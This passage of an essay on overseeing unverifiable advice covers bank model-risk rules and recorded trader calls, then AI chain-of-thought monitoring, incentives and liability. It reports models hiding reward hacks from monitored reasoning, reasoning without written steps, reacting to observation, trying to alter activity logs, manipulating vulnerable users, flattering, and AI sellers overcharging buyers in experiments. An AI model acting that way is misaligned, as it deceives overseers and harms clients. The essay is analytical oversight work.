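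The regulators replaced this guidance in April 2026. The new version, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, keeps effective challenge, and reviewers must still have expertise, enough independence to be objective, and the standing to bring about changes. It calls for banks to compare a model's outputs with real outcomes, including through back-testing, of which the Basel check is an example. If a model's theory is impractical to assess, a bank may instead compare the model with others or use methods that help people interpret its results. The principles also apply to models bought from vendors who won't reveal the code.

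The new version puts less weight on separating the people who build a model from those who review it. It says that the quality of a review depends on its rigour rather than on how the bank organises its staff. That is true of a single review, because a colleague can be more thorough than an outsider. But an overseer who cannot assess a review's rigour can still see who carried it out and who pays them. Missner had access to the correct value of Gibson's contracts but had no reason to pass it on.

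The revised guidance would suit AI advice fairly well, since it allows a bank to judge a model by its results when the bank can't assess the theory behind it. But a footnote excludes generative and agentic AI, the kinds that write text and take actions. A bank can use the guidance to validate a traditional statistical model that scores loan applicants. If an AI agent instead reads the applications and recommends decisions, the footnote says only that the bank's own risk management should guide the choice of controls.

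The exclusion matters less in practice because the guidance is not binding even for the models it covers. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) states that supervisors will not criticise a bank for departing from the guidance, and that it is mainly relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The agencies also announced that they would ask for comments on banks' use of AI, including the kinds the guidance leaves out.

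Two other documents have begun to fill the gap. OCC (2026) provides a framework for examining banks' use of what it calls "Super Intelligence", including in credit decisions and customer service. It covers testing, performance monitoring and independent challenge, and sorts systems into tiers by risk. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that the umbrella group for state regulators, who supervise about 79 percent of US banks, has a similar guide, with questions for examiners to ask and documents to request. For AI advice, an examiner could begin by asking how many past recommendations the bank has compared with outcomes, who chose them, and whether the system could have detected that it was being tested.

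## Record how the advice was made

An overseer who compares recommendations with outcomes can learn how often an adviser is wrong, but seldom why. A record made while the adviser was working can help explain the errors. Bankers Trust had such a record because it automatically taped telephone conversations about transactions, mainly to settle disputes over trades. Other banks did the same. After P&G sued, it obtained 6,500 of these recordings and 300,000 pages of documents, covering nine clients who had lost money. The court unsealed P&G's account of this material in October 1995, and Holland and colleagues published extracts.

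### What the bank's staff told each other

On one tape, two bank employees discuss P&G's first swap. One asks whether P&G understands what it has done. "They understand what they did but they don't understand the leverage, no," the other replies. Asked how much the bank is obliged to tell P&G, the second employee says it should explain what a bad outcome would mean in the payout formula, which is roughly all the bank told P&G.

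This kind of evidence is strong because the speakers were talking to a colleague, not an overseer, and in November 1993 nobody had yet sued. By 1995 the lawsuit gave P&G's staff good reason to remember being misled and the bank's staff good reason to remember explaining everything. People also quickly change what they say once they remember that they have an audience. On a training video, an instructor tells new employees that the bank can get between two companies and "rip them off", then takes it back because he has realised that he is on film. The bank called the remark a poor attempt at humour.

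The most useful recordings gave P&G a figure to compare with what the bank had told a client. P&G alleged that the bank told one client, Sequa, that some amendments to its contract would cost nothing. In an internal call, staff valued the amendments at minus $600,000 for Sequa and put the bank's profit at $200,000. Another client, Jefferson Smurfit, received $1.17 million for closing a contract that, according to P&G, the bank valued internally at $4.4 million.

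Remarks that show only an attitude are harder to use. One internal document allegedly included a "rip-off factor" of seven basis points, or 0.07 percent, in the bank's profit on a proposed deal. P&G took the phrase as proof of institutional fraud, but it could also be a crude name for the margin any dealer adds to a price. The bank said comments like these were out of context, according to Usborne in *Bankers Trust accused in $195m 'rip-off' lawsuit*.

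### Why the tapes came too late

P&G heard the recordings only after it had locked in its losses and gone to court. Even with earlier access, an overseer would have struggled to get through them. If the average tape ran for half an hour, listening to them all would have taken one person about a year and a half of full-time work.

The bank also used its tapes as evidence of the lesson it had given P&G in October 1993. It conceded that some remarks were "irresponsible and regrettable" and said it had disciplined the speakers, but denied that the remarks proved deception. The settlement did not resolve that dispute.

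Recordings had mixed results in the bank's other cases. One recording included both the real loss and the reported loss, and it helped Gibson Greetings get a favourable settlement. But the Federal Reserve dismissed its case over the rewritten formula, even though the traders had been recorded discussing it. A private remark may show what someone intended without showing that they misled a client.

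### Duties to record, and private phones

Regulators have since made the banks' practice mandatory. Since January 2018, EU law has required investment firms to record phone calls and keep electronic messages that relate to client orders or to the firm's own trading, even if no trade follows. Firms must keep these records for five years, or seven if the regulator asks. They must also tell clients that they record calls, and take reasonable steps to stop staff from using private devices that the firm cannot record.

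The US CFTC requires swap dealers to keep the communications that lead to a swap, including telephone calls, and to make them searchable by transaction and client. Dealers must keep most swap records until five years after the contract ends, but recordings of calls for only one year. P&G sued in October 1994, just under a year after signing its first swap. A client that took a few months longer to discover its losses might find that the dealer had erased the calls. A duty covering only what leads to a trade could also miss some of the most revealing conversations, such as one after the trade about how much of a client's loss to admit.

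Staff who know that their employer keeps records of one channel can use another. The SEC found that employees at 11 firms had done business on iMessage, WhatsApp and Signal since at least 2019, PLANADVISER reports. At the 26 firms in a later round of cases, supervisors and senior managers did so too, according to Finextra. The firms in the first large round of cases had failed to keep the substantial majority of such messages, according to ThinkAdvisor (2022).

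The penalties in the table come from ThinkAdvisor, Legal Dive, Reed Smith, Mayer Brown's *WhatsApp All Over Again* (2024) and Seward & Kissel (2024).

| Date | Regulators | Firms | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2021 | SEC and CFTC | JPMorgan | $200 million |
| September 2022 | SEC and CFTC | 11 | $1.81 billion |
| August 2023 | SEC and CFTC | 11 | $549 million |
| September 2023 | SEC | 10 | $79 million |
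| February 2024 | SEC | 16 | $81 million |
| August 2024 | SEC | 26 | $393 million |

These rounds alone total about $3.1 billion. Most of the firms in the 2022 cases had to admit wrongdoing, which Goodwin's *SEC and CFTC Send Powerful Message With $2 Billion in Fines* (2022) describes as quite rare. The regulators gave lower penalties to firms that reported themselves. In February 2024, one such firm paid $1.25 million, while the others paid $8 million to $16 million.

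Some staff probably moved to avoid leaving a record, and others may simply have used the app that their clients used. The fines do not establish their reasons. Either way, the official archive is no longer complete, and its gaps are probably not random. These gaps harm clients as well as regulators. P&G got its tapes through discovery, in which one side in a lawsuit obtains the other's documents. The regulatory expert Louis Straney explains in American Banker's *SEC's latest WhatsApp probe nets $393M from LPL, RayJay and more* that missing texts make it harder for clients to recover money after misconduct.

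### The written reasoning of an AI model

A chain of thought, the reasoning an AI model writes before it answers, has some of the strengths of the tapes. The model writes it while working on the problem, rather than to explain its advice to a reader. Developers can have another AI model read it and alert people to anything suspicious.

Suppose a system recommends fund A to a retired client. The recommendation looks reasonable, and its results will not be clear for years. But the system's chain of thought records that fund B is cheaper and that the operator's instructions favour fund A. A reader of that record can see what the advice alone would not show, that the recommendation came from a conflict of interest and not a mistake.

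Guan and colleagues found in *Monitoring Monitorability* that monitors that read a model's chain of thought outperformed those that saw only its actions. They judged leading models to be generally but not perfectly monitorable, meaning a monitor could usually tell what a model was doing from the available evidence. Longer chains of thought were typically easier to monitor.

Like the tapes, these records are useful only if somebody reads them. In *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Davies and Bearman (2026) discuss a 2026 hacking incident involving OpenAI's agents and the AI company Hugging Face, which they consider arguably the most significant publicly acknowledged case of unsanctioned activity by AI agents. OpenAI has said that its monitoring system would probably have caught the activity, but the system was not running at the time.

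### Is the text the reasoning itself?

On the tapes, traders expressed thoughts they already had. The Bankers Trust employee would have known that P&G did not understand the leverage even without saying so on the phone. A model's written reasoning, by contrast, can be part of the computation. Most people cannot multiply two eight-digit numbers in their heads, so they write down the intermediate steps, and anyone who finds the paper can see how they did it. Similarly, a model may be unable to solve a hard problem without writing out its steps.

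When a model has to write out its reasoning to reach an answer, its chain of thought can be better evidence than a tape. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) relies on this. A developer would have to show that the model cannot do the dangerous part of the reasoning without writing it down, and that a monitor can extract what it wrote. The text would not have to be a completely faithful account of how the model reached its answer.

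A chain of thought can be worse evidence than a tape when the model does not need the text to reach its answer. Davies and Bearman describe three ways it can mislead. The model may have already settled on an answer and then written a plausible justification. It may need to write something to compute the answer, even though the words do not correspond to the computation. Or the wording may carry information that an ordinary reader cannot see. No single test detects all three, so Davies and Bearman want developers to publish the results of several.

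An overseer can make a simpler check first. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes asking whether a person can follow the text and whether it contains all the reasoning the answer required. If a system recommends putting 37 percent of a pension fund into bonds, and the only reason in its chain of thought is that bonds are safer than shares, the 37 percent must have come from somewhere else. A text that passes this check can still be unfaithful, because a coherent and complete argument may not be the one that produced the answer.

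### Training can spoil the record

If a developer finds bad intentions in a model's chain of thought and tries to train them away, the model can learn to stop writing them down while still acting on them.

Google DeepMind measured this in a small training run that was not part of any product, according to its report on Gemini 4 Argon, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). The researchers looked at reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward in a way that the developer did not intend. They gave the training process access to the model's reasoning and had it score that reasoning. The share of hacks that the model did not mention in its text rose from 11.2 percent at the start to 36.4 percent by the end. Signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26 percent, while words associated with hacking became 61 percent less common. In a comparable run where the training process had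 no access to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its hacks about as often as before.

A monitor that relied on the text would have recorded a fall in hacking, although the total rose. Suppose the model committed 1,000 hacks at the start, and that this number rose by the same 26 percent, to 1,260. The number of hacks visible in the text would have fallen from 888 to about 801, while the number not visible would have risen from 112 to about 459.

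Avoiding direct rewards for the written reasoning may not be enough. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak and colleagues, 2025) points out that a model uses some of the same parameters to write its reasoning and its answers, so training the answers to look good may affect the reasoning too. Developers who use a monitor to find and repair faults in their training may also, over many rounds, end up favouring models whose faults the monitor misses. Still, Korbak and colleagues do not reject all training on reasoning, because it could also make models reason more safely and help people supervise tasks whose results are hard to evaluate.

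Some of the damage appears to be reversible. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) studied models that had become harder to monitor after being trained to write shorter reasoning. Further training generally restored some of the lost monitorability while keeping much of the reduction in length. The tests used science, mathematics and general exam questions, so it is uncertain how well the method would work on a model with a reason to conceal something.

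### Models need the text less

In December 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that the record is also weakening as models become more capable. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) states that many of the properties that make models monitorable are declining, some faster than the institute had expected.

*AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report by 凤凰网科技, describes a test of how hard a mathematics problem a model can solve without writing out any steps. Difficulty was measured by the time a strong competition student would need. The article reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take such a student about 40 minutes, whereas the best earlier model in the tests had reached about 6 minutes. Many of the calculations behind a piece of financial advice would take a competent person less than 40 minutes.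 If the result carries over from mathematics, a model could do such calculations without leaving any written steps to read.

AISI also asked models to leave specified content out of their written reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones, though they still struggled to continue doing it over tens of thousands of words. The models were following explicit instructions, so the test does not show how often they would omit content in ordinary use.

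Developers' own results mostly point the same way. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI described models' reasoning as generally easy to monitor, but by September it reported that GPT-6 Astra had substantially more control over its chain of thought than its predecessors. Google DeepMind found that Gemini 4 Argon had no more control than Gemini 3.1 Pro, after adjusting for text length. This is only weak reassurance because, according to Cheng, Gemini 3.1 Pro had more control than any current model. Nobody knew this when Google released the model, because the test did not yet exist.

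AI models can also react to being monitored, like the instructor who noticed the camera. OpenAI found that its agents wrote markedly less reasoning when it told them that a monitor was watching. In one AISI test, Gemini 4 Argon wrote that evaluators were reading its chain of thought.

Wang, Low and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, traced part of the trend to pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict a vast amount of text. Researchers measure success at this stage by perplexity. If a model gives the words that actually come next probabilities p₁ to pₙ, its perplexity is

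exp(−(ln p₁ + … + ln pₙ) ÷ n)

A perplexity of 10 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found that models with lower perplexity reason better without written steps, and that some changes in a model's design also improve this ability. Training with rewards, or on text that other models wrote, can increase a model's control over what it writes. These are imperfect measures of monitorability, but the researchers conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they become more intelligent.

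A developer therefore cannot preserve the record just by avoiding one bad practice, because better prediction helps make a model useful. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence of the link and calls on all leading developers to publish their own figures, as OpenAI has done. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially for misbehaviour that is hard to hide or that takes long reasoning to carry out, but it sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

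### Choices for the overseer

The safest records of AI advice are those that do not depend on the model's account of itself: the operator's instructions, the facts about the client, the documents the system consulted, its actions and its final recommendation. In the experiments with sponsored flights, anyone who read the operator's instructions would have learned about the sponsorship without seeing any reasoning. The chain of thought is also useful to record. The overseer should keep all of this where the adviser cannot change it, because OpenAI's agents have tried to alter their own activity records. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, found no evidence that they succeeded in altering their reasoning.

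Whoever reads the model's reasoning should not profit from the advice. This may be hard to arrange because developers have reasons to keep raw chains of thought private. Competitors could train their own models on this text, which sometimes contains dangerous information that the model leaves out of its answer. Davies and Bearman therefore recommend giving access to qualified third parties, such as governments and accredited researchers. A client who cannot get access can still ask the developer how readable and faithful the model's reasoning is, how much misconduct the developer's monitor misses, and how much access to the reasoning helps the monitor. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have each published some, but not all, of this information.

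Reading records only after a loss, as with the Bankers Trust tapes, focuses on the cases that matter most to the client. But it misses bad advice that happened to turn out well, and it comes too late to prevent the first loss. Reading records at random can find a problem earlier. If one record in 100 contains clear evidence of misconduct, a random sample of 300 will very probably include at least one of them. An AI monitor could read every record and pass the suspicious ones to people, who would also read a random sample of the rest to see what the monitor misses.

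The hardest choice is whether to reward or punish an adviser for what is in the record. A bank that dismisses everyone who makes a damaging remark on tape will teach the rest to make such remarks where they aren't recorded. It does better to punish the mistreatment of clients and the use of unrecorded channels, and to treat staff who report a problem more leniently, as the SEC did with firms. With an AI system, an overseer can use the chain of thought to block a recommendation or start an investigation without training the model on the text. If the developer then retrains the model until the alerts stop, they may have stopped only because the model no longer writes down what it is doing.

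The overseer can test for this by inventing clients and switching which product the operator prefers. For the cases where the recommendation switches too, the overseer calculates how often the chain of thought mentions the operator's preference. If that share falls from 90 percent to 60 percent after retraining, the chain of thought has become a worse guide to what influences the system's recommendations, even if the monitor raises fewer alerts.

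## Set what the adviser gains and loses

Tests and records help an overseer find bad advice after the adviser has given it. An overseer can also change what the adviser gains or loses by giving advice, without understanding the advice. If a selfish adviser loses more than it gains by giving bad advice, it will give good advice even to a client who cannot check it. This works only if someone detects enough of the bad advice and the adviser knows which advice is good.

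### When honest advice pays

*Misselling through Agents* (Inderst and Ottaviani, 2009) models a firm whose salespeople both find customers and advise them. Misselling means selling a product to someone it does not suit. In the simplest version of the model, the salesperson knows whether the product suits the customer. The firm pays the salesperson a salary, w, plus a commission, b, for making a sale. If the sale is unsuitable, the firm discovers this with probability c, for example because the customer complains, and then pays neither salary nor commission.

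Turning an unsuitable customer away therefore earns w, while selling to that customer earns (1 − c)(w + b) on average. Honesty pays if

w ≥ (1 − c)(w + b), which is the same as w ≥ b × (1 − c) ÷ c

If the commission is $1,000 and the firm discovers one unsuitable sale in five, the salary at stake must be at least $4,000. With a salary of $3,000, the salesperson would earn $3,000 by being honest and an average of $3,200 by misselling.

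| Chance that the firm discovers an unsuitable sale | Salary needed to make honesty pay, with a $1,000 commission |
|---|---|
| 50% | $1,000 |
| 20% | $4,000 |
| 10% | $9,000 |
| 5% | $19,000 |
| 1% | $99,000 |

The required salary rises steeply as detection gets harder. This is a problem for credence goods, because a client who never learns that a swap was overpriced won't complain.

Cutting the commission would also remove the temptation, but the salesperson needs a reason to look for customers. If each approach takes $100 worth of effort and one in ten leads to a suitable sale, the commission must be at least $1,000. If the product suits only half as many people, the commission must be $2,000, and the salary needed to deter misselling at a detection rate of 20 percent doubles to $8,000. Products that suit few people are therefore the most tempting to missell. Inderst and Ottaviani show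 that standards rise when one employee finds customers and another advises them, because the firm doesn't have to reward the adviser for finding customers. An overseer can check for this separation without knowing anything about the product.

### How firms can undo a penalty

In this model, fines and compensation fall on the firm, which then decides how to pay and supervise its staff. A higher expected penalty leads to better advice. If a firm that sells through employees can set its own penalty, it will set it too low, because the extra salary that keeps them honest is a cost to the firm. For society, that salary is only a transfer from the firm to its staff. This is an argument against letting an industry body set penalties.

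A firm can also respond to a penalty by changing its commissions. In *Financial Advice* (2012), Inderst and Ottaviani consider an adviser who recommends one of two products. Suppose that product A pays the adviser $300 more than product B, and that an unsuitable sale costs the adviser $1,000 in liability, lost reputation or guilt. An unbiased adviser would recommend A whenever it was more likely than B to suit the client, but this adviser will recommend A whenever its chance of being the better fit is above 35 percent. At 35 percent, recommending A instead of B raises the chance of an unsuitable sale from 35 to 65 percent, which adds $300 to the adviser's expected cost and exactly offsets the extra commission.

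If a regulator triples the cost of an unsuitable sale to $3,000, the threshold rises to 45 percent, close to the ideal of 50. But if the provider of product A then triples the extra commission to $900, the threshold falls to 35 percent. *When Liability is Not Enough* (Honda, Inderst and Ottaviani, 2022) finds the same response in a more elaborate model, where firms react to stricter liability by paying advisers larger bonuses, and the bias does not change. A regulator who raises penalties therefore also needs to monitor what advisers are paid.

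Capping commissions has drawbacks too. *Competition through Commissions and Kickbacks* (Inderst and Ottaviani, 2012) shows that caps and mandatory disclosure can have unintended effects on welfare, because commissions also make advisers respond to supply-side conditions such as providers' costs. For example, a provider that can supply an equally good product more cheaply can afford to pay a higher commission, which steers clients towards it.

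### Liability in the laboratory

These results are theoretical, but *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) tested two remedies on 936 students, who played buyers and sellers for 16 rounds. The game resembles a visit to a garage. Each buyer has a minor or a serious fault, both equally likely, and only the seller can tell which. A minor repair costs the seller 2 points and fixes only a minor fault. A major repair costs 6 points and fixes either. The seller sets a price for each repair, and the buyer then decides whether to trade. A working car is worth 10 points to the buyer, and anyone who does not trade receives 1.6 points.

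The liability rule required the seller to fix the fault. The verifiability rule allowed the seller to charge only for the repair carried out, but the seller could still choose the wrong repair. Standard theory predicted that either rule would make the market fully efficient. The table gives the results when each buyer was matched with one anonymous seller.

| | Neither rule | Liability | Verifiability | Both rules |
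|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers who traded | 45% | 82% | 50% | 82% |
| Serious faults that received only a minor repair | 53% | Impossible | 60% | Impossible |
| Share of the possible gains from trade achieved | 18% | 84% | 16% | 81% |

Verifiability failed because of the prices sellers chose. If a seller charges 6 for a minor repair and 10 for a major one, the seller earns 4 points either way and has no reason to cheat. But sellers chose prices with equal profits only about 4 percent of the time. The most common prices were 6 and 8, which look fair but earn 4 points on a minor repair and only 2 on a major one. An overseer who cannot judge a recommendation can still ask what the adviser would have earned from recommending something else.

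Competition did not replace liability. It lowered prices and attracted more buyers, but with neither rule the market achieved only 13 percent of the possible gains. Buyers learned slowly from bad experiences because no repair was too small for a minor fault. Without liability, buyers in the basic version earned about 1 point a round, less than they would have received by staying out of the market.

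The experiment made liability look easier to enforce than it is, because the computer prevented sellers from leaving a fault unfixed, which is equivalent to a detection rate of 100 percent in the misselling model. Liability is also harder to apply to investment advice than to car repair. A mechanic can promise a working car, but an adviser cannot promise a profit, and a loss does not prove that the advice was bad. Even in the experiment, sellers who had to fix the fault but could bill for either repair still overcharged, billing 75 percent of minor repairs at the major price.

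### Commissions, and Britain's ban

It is usually hard to prove that a commission caused bad advice, because the client might have had some reason to want the more expensive product. Mark Egan's *Brokers versus Retail Investors* (2019) largely avoids this problem by studying reverse convertibles, bonds that pay high interest but may repay the investor in a company's shares if their price falls far enough. Banks sometimes sold two versions that were identical except that one paid less interest. No informed buyer would choose the worse version, yet many people bought it. Brokers earned on average 1.12 percentage points more for selling it, or $112 on a $10,000 investment.

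Britain removed this incentive for most retail investments at the end of 2012. Advisers could no longer accept commission from the companies whose products they recommended, and had to agree a charge with the client instead. A review for the regulator two years later found that sales had fallen for products that used to pay high commissions, which suggests that commissions had influenced the advice.

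However, some people lost access to advice. The *Financial Advice Market Review* (2016), by the Treasury and the FCA, reported that the share of advice firms requiring clients to have more than £100,000 to invest rose from about 13 percent in 2013 to 32 percent in 2015. If a recommendation takes £1,500 worth of work, the fee is 0.3 percent of a £500,000 portfolio but 7.5 percent of a £20,000 one. Under the old system, clients also paid for advice, but the cost was hidden in the product, and commissions on large investments could subsidise work for small savers.

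The ban was not the only cause. Britain raised the qualifications advisers needed at the same time, and several large banks withdrew from advising ordinary customers. Some of the clients who lost an adviser may have been better off without one. Still, a regulator who bans commissions should plan for people who cannot or will not pay a fee. AI could help because it makes advice much cheaper to produce, but a company that offers a free chatbot still needs income, and commissions are an obvious source.

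### Keeping part of the risk

Making an adviser share a client's losses is another way to align their interests. Before 2008, many lenders sold their mortgages to investors soon after making them. In Inderst and Ottaviani's 2009 model, a lender that resells more of its loans applies a lower standard and pays its staff relatively more in commission, if unsuitable borrowers cost more to serve.

After the crisis, the European Union and the United States required the sellers of many securitised loans to keep at least 5 percent of the risk. How much a seller loses depends on the form of this stake. If a $100 million pool of loans loses $4 million, a seller that holds 5 percent of every tranche loses $200,000, while a seller that holds a junior tranche covering the first $5 million of losses bears the whole $4 million. Both forms can satisfy the American rule, which also exempts home loans that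 meet certain standards.

Some evidence suggests that such stakes help. *How Important Is Having Skin in the Game?* (2012), by Cem Demiroglu and Christopher James, found that loans in American mortgage securities from before the crisis defaulted less often when the original lender was affiliated with the firm that packaged or serviced them. *The Impact of Risk Retention Regulation on the Underwriting of Securitized Mortgages* (2020), by Craig Furfine, found that commercial mortgages became safer after the 5 percent rule took effect, with less debt relative to the property's value and more income to cover the payments, but that borrowers paid markedly higher interest rates. Neither study fully isolates the effect, partly because affiliated lenders may have differed from others in ways besides their stake.

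A stake in the outcome does not help if the adviser misjudges the risk. ACA's parent company had insured most of the Abacus deal, and several banks that created mortgage securities lost billions on the senior tranches they had kept. *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble* (Ing-Haw Cheng, Sahil Raina and Wei Xiong, 2014) uses the homes people in the business bought for themselves as evidence of what they believed. It reports that mid-level managers in securitisation were, on average, no more cautious about buying houses in 2004–2006 than comparable people outside the business, and that some aggressively increased their exposure to housing. If they had known that a crash was coming, they would probably have protected their own money.

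### Advisers who follow their own advice

Juhani Linnainmaa, Brian Melzer and Alessandro Previtero found the same pattern among ordinary financial advisers. For *The Misguided Beliefs of Financial Advisors* (2021), they studied the personal accounts of thousands of Canadian advisers and the accounts of their clients. The advisers traded often, bought funds that had recently done well, and preferred expensive actively managed funds to cheap index funds. They gave their clients similar portfolios, with similarly poor results.

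These advisers kept investing in the same way after they left the industry, when they no longer had clients to reassure by holding bad funds. Most of them apparently believed in what they sold. The finding also weakens the popular test of asking what an adviser owns, because the answer may show that the adviser is honest but is little evidence that the advice is good.

This limits every remedy based on pay or penalties. A commission ban would not have changed what these advisers believed, and they already had a stake in the result, so adding to it would have made little difference. Incentives can still help indirectly, by giving an adviser or an employer a reason to look for mistakes. Finding those mistakes requires evidence of what works, such as a comparison of each adviser's portfolios with an index fund.

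Egan's result is compatible with this one. No belief about the market could justify selling the version of a bond that pays less interest. But advisers can sincerely prefer active funds, and an industry that earns more from those funds has little reason to correct that preference.

### The reward an AI model is trained on

An AI model has no savings or licence to lose. The closest counterpart to a human adviser's pay is the reward in training, where developers adjust the model to make highly rated answers more likely. This training can shape the model's advice even if the model has no desire for the reward.

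Suppose that in training an accepted answer earns one point, a rejected answer loses three, and "I don't know" earns zero. If evaluators accept every right answer and reject every wrong one, a model that is right with probability p earns p − 3(1 − p) on average by answering. This is positive only if p is above 75 percent, so training should favour "I don't know" below that level. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025) proposed scoring of this kind. It argued that most tests encourage guessing because they score a wrong answer no lower than "I don't know".

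Now suppose that the evaluators catch only 30 percent of wrong answers. The average reward for answering becomes

p + 0.7(1 − p) − 3 × 0.3(1 − p) = p − 0.2(1 − p)

This is positive whenever p is above about 17 percent, so with the same penalty, the model now gains on average from giving even answers that are probably wrong. Restoring the threshold of 75 percent would take a penalty of more than 12 points. If evaluators also rejected some correct answers, a penalty that large could teach the model to answer hardly anything.

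In the misselling model, the chance of detection is fixed, but training an AI adviser can reduce it. When Jiaxin Wen and colleagues trained language models to win the approval of hurried checkers, the checkers accepted a larger share of the wrong answers afterwards. A penalty that was large enough at the start of training may therefore be too small by the end.

Later work found that such effects can be selective. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Marcus Williams and colleagues trained models on feedback from simulated users. Even when only 2 percent of users were open to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving normally with most others. An overseer who read 50 random conversations would expect to see one with such a user.

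In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, because it flattered users and endorsed their doubts and impulses. The company explained in *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025) that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the signal that had limited flattery. The update had done well in automated tests and a trial with users, although some expert testers had felt something was slightly off.

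The calculation above suggests two remedies. Developers can reward results where they are available, as with forecasts and calculations, and raise the chance of detection elsewhere, for example with a capable critic. Inderst and Ottaviani's point about separating tasks also applies, because a company that rewards one model both for advising users and for keeping them in the conversation recreates the salesperson's conflict. The company could leave engagement out of the adviser's reward.

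### Language models as sellers

In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, Erlei and Meub (2026) ran the garage experiment with GPT-5.1, an OpenAI language model from 2025, playing four competing sellers and four buyers. They gave some sellers no particular objective and told others to maximise their own earnings, care only about fairness, or maximise the joint earnings of buyer and seller.

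In single-round markets with no rules, sellers without an objective always planned to carry out the minor repair and charge for the major one, and buyers avoided them. Under liability, every buyer traded. When the same agents met for 16 rounds without liability, prices fell and most buyers traded, but the sellers kept cheating. The table compares how often sellers under-repaired serious faults in repeated, anonymous markets with no rules. The human figures come from the experiment by Dulleck and colleagues.

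| Sellers | Serious faults that received only a minor repair |
|---|---|
| People | 73% |
| GPT-5.1, no objective | 99.8% |
| GPT-5.1, told to maximise its own earnings | 100% |
| GPT-5.1, told to care only about fairness | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.1, told to maximise joint earnings | 6.4% |

A single sentence of instructions therefore mattered more than competition. Letting buyers recognise individual sellers had small and inconsistent effects, and verifiability often made the market less efficient. The AI buyers' choices depended mainly on prices and little on what each seller stood to gain. These results may not describe how a current model would advise a real client. The model's instructions were to find a strategy for playing a game, which may have encouraged selfish play, and they did not mention cars or patients. But a business that deploys an AI seller may well give it a similar instruction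 to earn as much as possible.

Erlei (2025), in *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty*, had people buy from human sellers or from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older Anthropic model told to maximise the seller's earnings. With no rules, 44 to 50 percent of buyers approached the AI sellers, compared with 66 percent for human sellers. The buyers were right to be wary, because the AI always did the minor repair and charged the major price, while most of the human sellers were honest. Under a liability rule, about 78 percent of buyers approached each kind of seller, so a firm rule made up for the lack of trust.

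One version of the AI received data on 300 choices by human buyers and learned from it what buyers trusted. Under the verifiability rule, it then set prices that earned the same profit on both repairs, as an honest seller would, so buyers had no way to tell it from one. It attracted 67 percent of buyers, the same share as the human sellers, and gave all of them the minor repair.

Erlei also let human sellers hand their decisions to the AI and choose its objective. Many chose joint earnings over their own. When buyers could see the objective, they favoured these sellers, and the market did better than one with only human sellers. The gain disappeared when the objective was hidden. An operator could similarly publish its instructions to an AI adviser, but an auditor would need to confirm that those instructions are the ones in use. Published instructions would not reveal a bias from training.

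### Liability for developers and deployers

Since a model cannot pay damages, liability has to fall on its developer or on the deployer, the business that offers it to clients. The law on this is unsettled. The European Union withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive, and *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports renewed calls for legislation after recent incidents involving AI agents. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers software sold from 9 December 2026. It compensates for injury, property damage and data loss, but not for purely financial losses, so it offers little to someone who followed bad investment advice.

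In the United States, Representative Lori Trahan's proposed CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, 2026). The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties (Transformer, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026). Neither was law in early December 2026. Both proposals seem better suited to an agent that breaks into a stranger's computer than to an adviser that misleads its own user. A client who follows a chatbot's pension advice may not count as a third party, and the advice is not obviously an action against anyone.

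One objection to liability is that clients would struggle to prove their case. Markets fall for many reasons, and Erlei and Meub note that it is often impossible to prove an expert's fraud or negligence. Responsibility is also hard to divide. If a bank adapts a developer's model, adds its own instructions and connects it to a faulty database, each company can blame the other. Strict liability could lead providers to refuse to answer useful questions. A small company may not have the money to pay for the harm it causes, so the threat of damages would deter it much less. Some American states already require mortgage brokers to post a bond that covers their liability, and lawmakers could require the same of firms that deploy AI advisers.

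Liability is easier to prove if it is limited to failures that a court can verify, such as a hidden commission, a misstated fee or a missing suitability check. This would exclude advice that was merely poor, but a court would have trouble recognising such advice anyway. It makes sense to hold the deployer liable first, because it knows the client and chooses the model's instructions. The deployer could then recover its losses from the developer if the fault lay in the model.

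Liability could also lead to the correction of errors in AI advice, which it could not do for the Canadian advisers, because penalising a sincere adviser does not reveal the mistake to that adviser. An AI developer can run thousands of test cases, find an error that the model repeats with every client, and retrain the model. A developer that expects to pay for such errors has a reason to search for them, though it can find only those its tests can detect.

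## Limit what may be recommended

An overseer who cannot judge the advice, and does not trust incentives to keep it honest, can restrict what the adviser may recommend. The overseer can limit complexity so that somebody can check the advice, or allow advice that nobody can check but cap the losses it can cause. The overseer can also limit the adviser's freedom to act by reserving some decisions for people. All of these limits rule out some good advice, so they are a last resort.

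### Belgium's limit on complexity

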